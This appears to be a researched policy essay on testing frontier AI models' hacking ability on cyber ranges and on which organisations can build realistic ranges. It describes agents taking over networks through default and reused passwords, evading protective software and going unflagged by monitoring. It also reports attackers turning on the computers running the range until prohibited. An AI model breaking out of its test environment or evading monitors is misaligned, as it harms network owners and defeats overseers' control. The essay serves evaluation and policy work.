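The total of 16 includes machines that belonged to an earlier, fictional attacker. The paper presents the company result as a fall from 11 machines to 6, but the attacker also took only 6 in the other undefended session, when several workstations crashed. The longer time is better evidence that the defender helped, although it rests on one defended session. Opus 4.6 changed the company users' passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system, found the new passwords in its records and took over the network.

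On the range with two organisations, the attacker had about 48 hours in total without defenders and less than seven with them. The shortest session without defenders is a fairer comparison, and in that one the attacker took over three machines in about four hours. The defenders probably helped, but by less than the fall from 16 machines to none suggests. Alias2-mini put some of its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the network's firewalls, and the attacker still made no progress, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins.

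Staff of the company that supplies the two commercial ranges co-wrote the paper, and the company has an interest in showing that ranges with AI defenders are useful. The paper argues that such ranges will stay difficult because defenders improve along with attackers. But this makes scores from different years hard to compare, since a model could improve a great deal and still fail against a better defender. Improving the defenders also keeps the range realistic only if real organisations adopt similar ones.

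AI defenders have low token costs. One copy of Opus 4.6 defended all 30 machines for $1.31. But AI defenders also create a new containment problem, because some attackers that could not get past the defences began attacking the computers running the range, until the researchers explicitly prohibited this.

### Penalties for being noticed

Testers can penalise an agent for setting off alarms even if nobody is defending the network. The Last Ones has no such penalty, so an agent can guess thousands of passwords without consequence. In the defended tests reported in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker made more than 6,000 password guesses on the company's network, and its activity on the other range set off 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes. A score that doesn't account for this noise will overestimate an agent's chance of success against a monitored network.

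The noise an agent makes is also a poor measure of how easily defenders would catch it, because an agent with no reason to be quiet may make more noise than it needs to. Testers could tell the agent that alerts count against it, end an attempt after a set number of alerts, and compare the results with those of unrestricted attempts. They would only need monitoring software that behaves like the software on real networks.

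Even good monitoring software misses things. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes using frontier models to attack a staging version of AISI's research platform, a separate copy for testing changes that had the same detection systems as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, and a more advanced system flagged only some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials. The exercise did not test whether anyone would act on an alert in time to stop an intrusion.

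### Patches and protections

When a software company releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. An unpatched range is therefore easier to break into than a well-maintained network, though it may accurately represent a badly maintained one. The patches on Zero Energy date from before September 2026. AISI also turned off Windows features including Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the system. This could have made the range easier, since the agent's goal was to recover a scrambled password, but Credential Guard might not have blocked the routes the models took.

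An unchanged range also gets easier over time as the flaws in its software become public and newer models learn about them in training, which may explain part of an apparent improvement between models. But if testers install every new patch, they can no longer compare a new model fairly with an old one. They could keep one frozen copy of the range for comparisons and a current one for predicting attacks.

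### Planted and natural weaknesses

Builders who plant weaknesses guarantee a way through the network. A well-run company may have no such route, so a score from the range can overstate how well a model would do against a real network. It can also understate this, because real networks contain accidental weaknesses that no designer would think of. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Opus 4.6 took over the undefended company network using factory settings, reused passwords and the company's own administrative tools, without exploiting any software flaw. A builder who planted only sophisticated software flaws could make a range harder than many real networks.

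AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that Zero Energy has no planted route. This makes a success more convincing, but a failure is harder to interpret until some model has succeeded, because there may be no way in. The Astra models' success showed that a route existed, which made GPT-5.6 Sol's failures evidence about Sol rather than about the range.

The security company Irregular tested the same two generations of models on FrontierCyber, which also avoids planted weaknesses. The model gets a goal that testers can verify but no prepared route to it. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Sol's rates were 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite". Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so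 the difficulty ratings were a poor guide to what was difficult for the model.

### Physical control equipment

On a range that only simulates industrial equipment, testers can see whether an agent sends a harmful command but not how a real machine would respond. The score may be too high if a real plant has a safety device that would block the command, or too low if real controllers have faults that the simulation lacks. An agent may also get stuck in the office network and never reach the controllers, as Mythos Preview first did on Cooling Tower. Testers can avoid this by starting some attempts next to the equipment.

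### A small defended range or a large undefended one

How realistic a range is depends on the question being asked. A range with ten machines and a live security team is a better guide to whether a model could get past a bank's security team than one with 500 machines and no defenders. The larger range better represents a local authority with a sprawling network that nobody watches at night.

Even if a model succeeds against a large undefended network and a small defended one, those results are not enough to predict how it would do against a large, defended network. A larger network requires more actions from the attacker, which gives defenders more chances to notice. For example, if each machine the attacker touches has an independent 2% chance of revealing the attack, an attacker who touches ten machines has an 18% chance of being noticed, and one who touches 100 has an 87% chance. Testers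 therefore need a range that is both large and defended.

### An exact copy of one company's network

A perfect copy of a company's network is the most realistic range for questions about that company, but it may predict little about others. One example is the staging version of AISI's research platform. AISI gave its agents an ordinary researcher's access and told them to reach other people's data. The agents found a route that combined five separate steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route for less than £150 in tokens. The findings applied equally to the live platform, so AISI could fix a real weakness without disrupting its users.

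AISI's result shows that a frontier model can find an obscure route through one real system. It doesn't show how many other systems the model could get through, since a bank's cloud system, for example, may not have the same weakness. Suppose a model can always break into half of all company networks and never into the other half. Ten attempts on a copy of one network would all succeed or all fail, and either result would be misleading about companies in general. One attempt on each of ten randomly chosen networks would give a better estimate of the share the model can break into.

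More generally, if testers make n attempts on each of k randomly chosen networks, the variance of their estimate of the average success rate is

σ²_b/k + σ²_w/(kn)

where σ²_b measures how much the success rate differs between networks and σ²_w measures how much results vary between attempts on the same network. Extra attempts reduce only the second term, while extra networks reduce both. An institute with one excellent range can measure a model's performance on it very precisely and still know little about other networks.

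Exact copies are also hard to obtain. Ghanem said that good staging systems are rare even inside companies, because engineers would rather spend time securing the live system than keeping a copy up to date.

### Frontier models on real government code

The British government has also tried frontier models on real software. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, which its technology department and the NCSC published in June 2026, describes weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used the models to search their public code for weaknesses, with help from AISI and NCSC specialists. The teams could choose their own methods. One team passed each codebase through six AI agents in turn, each checking the previous agent's work, and a person then reviewed every result. Another ran ordinary scanning software first and had a model investigate the leads.

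In a month, the teams found 407 weaknesses and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per weakness. The most serious could have let an attacker bypass a login, expose data or run code on a government system. In one case, an outsider could have made a project's automated tools run commands by putting them in a comment on a proposed code change. That could have revealed the passwords and keys the tools used. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

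No range could have shown that these weaknesses existed in code that public services depend on. The exercise also showed how much human work follows a discovery. Agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, and some of the weaknesses they found were harmless because another protection was already in place. A range score doesn't measure this work, which defenders have to do before a model's discoveries make anyone safer.

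The exercise is much weaker evidence of whether a model could carry out an attack alone. Experts designed the methods and checked the results, and the agents read code rather than moving through a running network. Nobody knows how many weaknesses the agents missed, so we can't calculate a success rate from the 407 findings. On a range, testers know what counts as success and can repeat the attempt with another model.

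That repeatability matters most for comparing models. The government teams concluded that, with good methods, many models near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. Zero Energy, by contrast, clearly separated the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results don't contradict each other, because the code exercise took place before the Astra models came out. But similar performance at finding flaws in code doesn't guarantee similar performance on a network.

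In AISI's exercise on its own platform, reading the source code produced the most reports of serious weaknesses, but many turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. Running agents in the staging system took more preparation but gave more conclusive results, because an agent that reached another researcher's data proved the weakness was real. The government plans to extend its code exercise to private code, which outside attackers usually can't read. Weaknesses found there will help defenders, but they will be weaker evidence of what an outsider with the same model could find.

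## Whether only governments can build realistic target networks

Hardly anyone says outright that only governments can build realistic ranges, but politicians and companies have made broader claims that suggest it. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, made the strongest one when he said that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He was talking about assessing risk in general, not about building networks. He also said that the public shouldn't rely on developers "marking their own homework", which concerns who should judge a test, regardless of who builds it.

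Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which announces the company's agreements with CAISI and UK AISI, makes a weaker claim. Microsoft describes the expertise behind national security testing as "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with, and concludes that companies and governments have to do such testing together. It doesn't specify which of them builds the range.

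Other claims are about what governments should do, and would make sense even if private companies could do the same work. Anthropic (2025) told Congress that CAISI should set standards for testing frontier models for national security risks. In separate advice to the White House, it urged agencies to develop "robust capabilities" for evaluating American and foreign models. A forum post summarising that advice, *Anthropic's recommendations to OSTP for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, lists classified and unclassified computers for testing, and teams that combine AI and national security expertise.

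It is easy to confuse three different claims:

- Only governments can build adequate ranges. A single adequate private range would refute this.
- Governments build better ranges than anyone else. To support this, someone would have to compare them.
- Governments should pay for ranges. This could be true even if companies built every range, just as a government can pay a contractor to build a road.

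### The argument in four steps

The case for the first claim goes like this:

1. To judge how likely a model is to break into real networks, testers need realistic targets.
2. A realistic target needs things such as secret knowledge of attackers and defences, undisclosed vulnerabilities, critical-infrastructure equipment and legal authority.
3. Only governments have these things.
4. Therefore only governments can build adequate ranges.

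The conclusion follows only if at least one item in step 2 is both necessary and available only to governments. Industrial controllers may be necessary for some tests, but they don't meet the second condition if a water company can buy them too. A secret that only the NSA knows is unnecessary if adding it to a range doesn't change any model's score.

### Whether testers need realistic targets

The first premise is mostly right, and some of the best evidence for it comes from a test on a live network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten professionals with several AI agents on a large university network. The agents included ARTEMIS, which the researchers built themselves. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5 both in ARTEMIS and in an older system called CyAgent.

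On the Cybench puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues put down to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 with ARTEMIS outscored half of the ten professionals, but GPT-5 with CyAgent scored below all of them. The gap on the live network was large, yet someone who had seen only the puzzle results would have concluded that the choice of software hardly mattered. The sample was too small for proper statistical tests, and the scores rewarded finding and exploiting separate weaknesses, not taking over the whole network.

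Simple tests can rule out a danger, because a model that can't solve beginners' puzzles is very unlikely to take over a company's network. Such tests no longer work for this purpose on frontier models, which solve nearly all the puzzles. Testers can also use alternatives to a cyber range. Lin and colleagues used a live network, and the British government's teams searched their own code.

### Which ingredients change the result

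GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, a network whose published descriptions mention no classified material, in all twelve attempts. Adding a secret weakness, which usually makes a range easier, could not have raised that success rate, but a secret defence could have lowered it. A government's knowledge of defence is therefore likely to matter more than its knowledge of attack in ranges for the strongest models.

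A range can represent many real intrusions without containing any undisclosed vulnerabilities. In the experiments in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, every successful move from one machine to another relied on login credentials. The professionals in Lin and colleagues' study got in through default or weak passwords, outdated server software and a faulty web application.

Secret flaws matter more for testing whether a model can break into a well-maintained network, but governments aren't the only source of them. *AgentCyberRange*, a free collection of ranges from Fudan University in China, includes undisclosed flaws in real web applications. During the tests, agents also found a flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, that the researchers hadn't known about. Any range that runs real software is likely to contain flaws that nobody has found yet. A government that adds a secret flaw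 from its own stock risks revealing it to the model's developer if the model runs on the developer's servers.

Public reports can substitute for **secret knowledge of attackers**, since victims and investigators often describe how a break-in happened. *Incalmo* (2025), which presents a system that helps language models attack networks, used such reports to build a 50-machine replica of the network of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that hackers had breached. The replica reproduces the original layout, services and vulnerabilities. Another network in the paper, with 45 machines, is inspired by the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company.

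Public reports cover only intrusions that someone noticed and was willing to describe. An intelligence agency may know about others, which could change the design of a range meant to represent the best-protected targets. If the agency knows what foreign hackers can already do, it can also judge after a run whether the model's method would give them anything new. A cleared expert would have to read the transcript to make that judgement, but the range itself wouldn't have to be secret.

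**Critical-infrastructure equipment** can change the result of a test on operational technology, but makes little difference to a test on office computers. Governments don't own all of this equipment, since Colonial Pipeline, many utilities and all the large controller manufacturers are private companies. But a utility usually has no equipment to spare for an agent to damage, because its machines are serving customers. The national laboratories' advantage is real equipment set aside for experiments. A utility or manufacturer could do the same, but it would bear the whole cost while other companies shared the benefit.

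Legal authority mostly comes from the owner of the network. The university in Lin and colleagues' study had already set rules on what security testers could do and promised legal protection to those who followed them. The owner of a range can permit attacks on its own machines. Government authority is needed when the range copies a secret system, because only the government can lawfully share the details.

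Copies of secret systems are the clearest case of test networks that are necessary and that only governments can build. Whether a model could break into a particular military network depends on that network's layout and defences, which only people with government clearance may know. The same is true of secret methods of detecting intruders. But most of the targets that officials worry about, such as hospitals, banks, water companies and local authorities, are not secret in this way.

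### What private and academic builders have made

The table compares government ranges with networks that universities, companies and others have used to test AI attackers. A dash marks information missing from the published accounts used here.

| Target network | Who built or owns it | Machines | Defenders during AI attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | UK AISI, with SpecterOps | About 20 | None |
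| Zero Energy | UK AISI, with advice from the NCSC | – | Automatic protection, no security team |
| AgentCyberRange | Fudan University | 156 on eight networks | Decoys and protective software on some networks |
| Equifax replica | Researchers behind *Incalmo* | 50 | – |
| Pipeline-inspired network | Researchers behind *Incalmo* | 45 | – |
| Office part of the CIDeX 2025 exercise | Organisers of a large cyber-defence exercise | 46 | – |
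| Two commercial ranges | CYBER RANGES, a private company | About 20 and about 15 | AI agents in some sessions |
| Live university network | A large research university | About 8,000 | IT staff, who let the test continue |

The government ranges are not clearly more realistic than the private ones. The Last Ones is smaller than the Equifax replica, and the commercial ranges have had defenders that respond, which neither British range has. None of the networks combines large size, an active human security team and real industrial equipment. Neither private builders nor governments have therefore shown publicly that they can build a range adequate for every purpose. The NSA may have a much better one, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

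Fudan's networks average about 20 machines each, the same as The Last Ones, but they include features the British range lacks. Many machines have no planted weakness, so an agent can waste time on them. Some networks contain decoys that look like easy targets and protective software that blocks known attacks. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, solved 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks, or 46.3% with detailed hints. Some agents rewrote their attack code to get past the protective software, while others were fooled by the decoys.

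Those scores show that a university can build a varied, partly defended set of networks on which a strong model still fails most of the time. They don't show that Fudan's networks are more realistic than The Last Ones, which GPT-5.5 completed in three of ten attempts, because the tasks differ and Fudan's researchers allowed much less time. The researchers have released everything, so anyone can check the work, but a future model may learn the solutions in training.

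Other academics have used networks that already existed. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, tested an agent on Game of Active Directory, a ready-made practice network that imitates a company's Windows accounts. The agent took over some of the accounts. *AEGIS* (2026) tested two AI hacking tools on the office network of the CIDeX exercise, which has 30 staff computers, 11 servers and five pieces of network equipment. Each tool had three runs, which lasted 2 to 5.5 hours before infrastructure problems stopped them. A network built for an exercise can therefore be big and realistic enough to interest testers but too unreliable for long runs.

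### Companies that rent out ranges, and companies that test models

Companies have sold training ranges to armed forces and businesses for years. SimSpace's *How Cyber Ranges Are Evolving Into AI Proving Grounds* lists allied governments, militaries, companies and universities among the users of its ranges, which the company now also offers for testing AI agents. TechIntelPro's *SimSpace cyber range bridges AI training testing gap for security* also names US Cyber Command as a user. Alias Robotics tests its own models on a platform from CYBER RANGES, which its *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes as a designer of simulations for military and government clients.

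These are sales claims, and none shows that a military customer has tested a frontier model on a rented range. If they are accurate, though, some armed forces rely on private suppliers for at least part of their ranges' realism, which is evidence against the idea that only governments can provide it. The customers may add their own secret material after the supplier finishes.

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that companies were redesigning their hacking tests before the US government began to rethink its own. In June, Irregular, which works with OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments, released tests in which a model must run its own code on a remote machine, gain higher privileges or reach a restricted network. The security company Wiz and the evaluation company Vals AI have been developing similar tests.

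David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the field was "very far away from measuring" whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. His company's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. Slater sells AI attack testing, so he benefits if customers distrust the public benchmarks. He also made this criticism in July, before AISI published its results on Zero Energy. But it is a fair warning against assuming that every new private test uses a realistic network.

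Much less is public about the ranges that developers run in-house. OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so it doesn't lack computing power. Developers can also hire the same range builders that governments hire. Their weakness is their financial interest in the result, which would remain even if their ranges were perfect.

### The owners of real networks

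A company knows its own network better than any intelligence agency does. It has the firewall rules and the logs of past attacks, and it employs the people who would respond to a new one. A government that wants to copy a bank's network therefore needs the bank's help.

The real university network in Lin and colleagues' study had features that designers would struggle to invent. One old server's encryption was so outdated that modern web browsers refused to open its login page. The human testers gave up when their browsers failed, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in because they worked from a command line and could tell their software to ignore the problem. Four-fifths of the professionals found a serious weakness in another machine, but ARTEMIS missed it because exploiting it meant clicking through a graphical interface.

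Because the test ran on a live network, a researcher watched every agent and could stop it at any time, while someone from the IT department monitored the network. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked, so the study provides little evidence about whether the agents could have evaded a security team. The professionals worked for up to ten hours, while a commercial test of this kind usually takes one or two weeks. Lin and colleagues want to build copies of such environments, which would be ranges modelled on parts of real networks, so that others can repeat the tests.

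Owners may not want to take part, because a test could reveal embarrassing weaknesses and a copy of the network would help criminals find their way around the real one. A government can't remove these worries, but it could promise confidentiality, pay for the copy or combine features from several companies so that nobody recognises any one of them.

### Who built the government ranges

Governments have relied on private builders too. SpecterOps, for example, helped UK AISI build its ranges. The company describes its scenarios as its "greatest hits", taken from attacks its staff have carried out on clients' networks with permission. Some of the realism in the British ranges may therefore come from a contractor's commercial experience rather than from state secrets.

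The tools are also publicly available. Ghanem said in 2025 that his team was exploring Proxmox and Vagrant, two programs for running and setting up virtual machines. He also invited audience members who had built similar systems to talk to him. Money can partly solve the shortage of skilled builders he described, whether it comes from a government or a private organization.

Organizations outside government can build ranges, but there is still good reason to want a knowledgeable public customer. A defender of the government's role could argue that a contractor only builds what its customer asks for. AISI chose the research questions its ranges were built for, and NCSC staff reviewed the design of Zero Energy. SpecterOps might not have built anything as useful for AISI's research on its own initiative.

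### What governments bring

Even with these objections, governments have the advantage of being able to use classified knowledge and copy secret systems, as described above. Private employees with clearances can do much of this work too, as they do at the contractor-run national laboratories. It is therefore more accurate to say that nobody can build a secret range without the government's permission.

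The second advantage is independence from developers' money. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio got four and had to reduce the scope of its work. The AEF-1 standard for evaluators says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Even the university study received an unrestricted gift from OpenAI, although that doesn't mean the gift affected its findings.

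A government institute doesn't depend on developers for its income, but its staff may have worked for them. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Governments also depend on developers for access to unreleased models, as UK AISI found with Mythos 5.1. Public funding therefore removes only one conflict of interest. It matters more for running tests and judging results than for building the range, since a contractor can build a fair range for a customer who then tests the model without the contractor.

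The third advantage is that governments can fund a range for years without publishing or selling it. Universities reward researchers for publishing, but a published range gradually loses its value as information about it enters models' training data. Companies have to sell their ranges, sometimes to the developers whose models will later be tested on them. A government can keep its range closed and test every new model on it, even if no customer would pay for the comparison. It can also build ranges to answer questions that matter more to the public than to any buyer, such as whether a model could take over a small town's water supply.

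### What holds governments back

Low pay is the government's most obvious handicap. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in July 2026 that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants CAISI to attract talented people for limited "tours of duty". Temporary staff can bring recent industry experience, but a range also needs someone who stays long enough to remember why each machine is there and repair it three years later.

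CAISI's budget of $10 million a year has not risen since the 2024 financial year. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would give the centre a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks it will need about $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would require. The committee approved the bill unanimously, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the larger sum.

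The Brennan Center goes further, arguing that the administration has gutted and politicised the agencies now supposed to do the testing. This criticism covers regulators in general, so it applies less strongly to the national laboratories or UK AISI. But a government gains little from its theoretical advantages without staff who can use them.

There is little evidence of how much slow procurement, a common complaint about governments, has delayed ranges. No public comparison shows that a company would have finished a range like Zero Energy sooner than AISI did. Delays are a more plausible problem for small changes. If AISI had to hold a new competition each time it wanted a contractor to add a defender or repair a fault, models could improve faster than the range.

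Secrecy may be the most serious handicap of a government range because it weakens the advantage that sets the range apart. The more classified material a range contains, the fewer people can check it. A contractor's private range can be just as closed, so this handicap is relative to open academic work such as Fudan's.

### Ways of sharing the work

Since no single kind of organisation has every advantage, the sensible question is how to divide the work. For a test of whether a model could take over a regional water company, the division might look like this:

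1. Officials decide what the range has to show and which kinds of attacker and defender it should represent.
2. A contractor builds the office network from public information and its own experience of similar companies.
3. A water company or national laboratory supplies control equipment and checks that the layout is believable.
4. Cleared staff make a second copy and add any secret defences to it.
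5. A public institute runs the models on both copies and publishes what it can.

UK AISI's work with SpecterOps already resembles the first two steps. But SpecterOps also sells ranges to AI developers, and if a developer's model had practised on scenarios similar to the government's, its score would be too high. Governments should address this risk in the contract. They could require the contractor to keep certain scenarios exclusive, and could have a second company review them.

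Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of American states use cyber ranges to train public employees and find future staff, often together with colleges and universities. These ranges are meant for training people, so converting them to test AI models would take work. But they show that a public body can regularly use a range without owning everything in it. A university could also train some of the specialists that CAISI struggles to hire.

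Anthropic's suggestion to Congress implies another division of work, in which CAISI sets the standards and others may run the tests. This would need less public money than a network of government ranges, but the testing would depend heavily on whoever chooses and pays the testers.

### The White House accord and its auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, leaves that choice to the companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promised four layers of protection:

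1. Controls that monitor what a model can do in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and that stop it from breaking into systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the third promise, under which the auditor will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This audit covers the company's precautions, not how well its model can hack. An auditor could therefore fulfil the promise without a range, by reading logs and interviewing staff rather than letting a model attack a network.

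Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model cannot take over a small corporate network. An auditor could check the developer's records, or it could run the model on a range that the developer has never seen. The second check is much stronger, because it could reveal that the developer's tests used a badly configured agent or an unrealistic target. The accord neither requires the second check nor rules it out.

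Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since an outside auditor is more than self-policing, but the companies choose the auditor and help write the audit rules.

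Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture shows how a private evaluator could have a conflict of interest. In mid-September, before the accord, Anthropic announced that Accenture evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. NPR reports that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to encourage companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. That business gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy. The evaluators may still do excellent work, and their access could let them see things that a visiting government tester would miss.

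There are also few auditors. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, estimates that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI. Few of them are likely to have a large range and the staff to maintain it. A government could lend a range to auditors that have access to a company's models, as long as neither the auditors nor the company control it. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its promises into law, and that would be a good time to add such a requirement.

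### The claim that survives

Universities and companies can also build realistic target networks. They have built ranges as large and as well defended as the publicly known government ranges, and contractors helped build some of those government ranges. Only governments, and contractors working with their permission, can build ranges that copy secret systems or use secret defences.

No one has shown that governments build better ranges. Zero Energy is demanding and has unusually good public documentation, but nobody has run the same models on it and on a comparable private range to see which better predicts success on real networks. The case for having governments run the tests and judge the results is stronger, because developers don't pay them.

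The best-supported version of the case for government ranges is that governments should pay for some ranges and decide what they measure. Everyone who depends on a hospital or a power company benefits from knowing what a new model could do to it, but no single customer has much reason to pay for that knowledge and share it. This argument holds even if a private company builds the ranges. Not every range needs to be public, since developers and security companies will keep building ranges for their own purposes.

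The NSA could test how much secret knowledge adds by running ten models on two versions of the same range, one with classified defences and one without. If the same four models passed its threshold on both, an ordinary range would have been enough for that decision. If four passed on one version and only one passed on the other, the case for a government range would be much stronger. The NSA could publish how many models passed on each version without revealing any of the defences.
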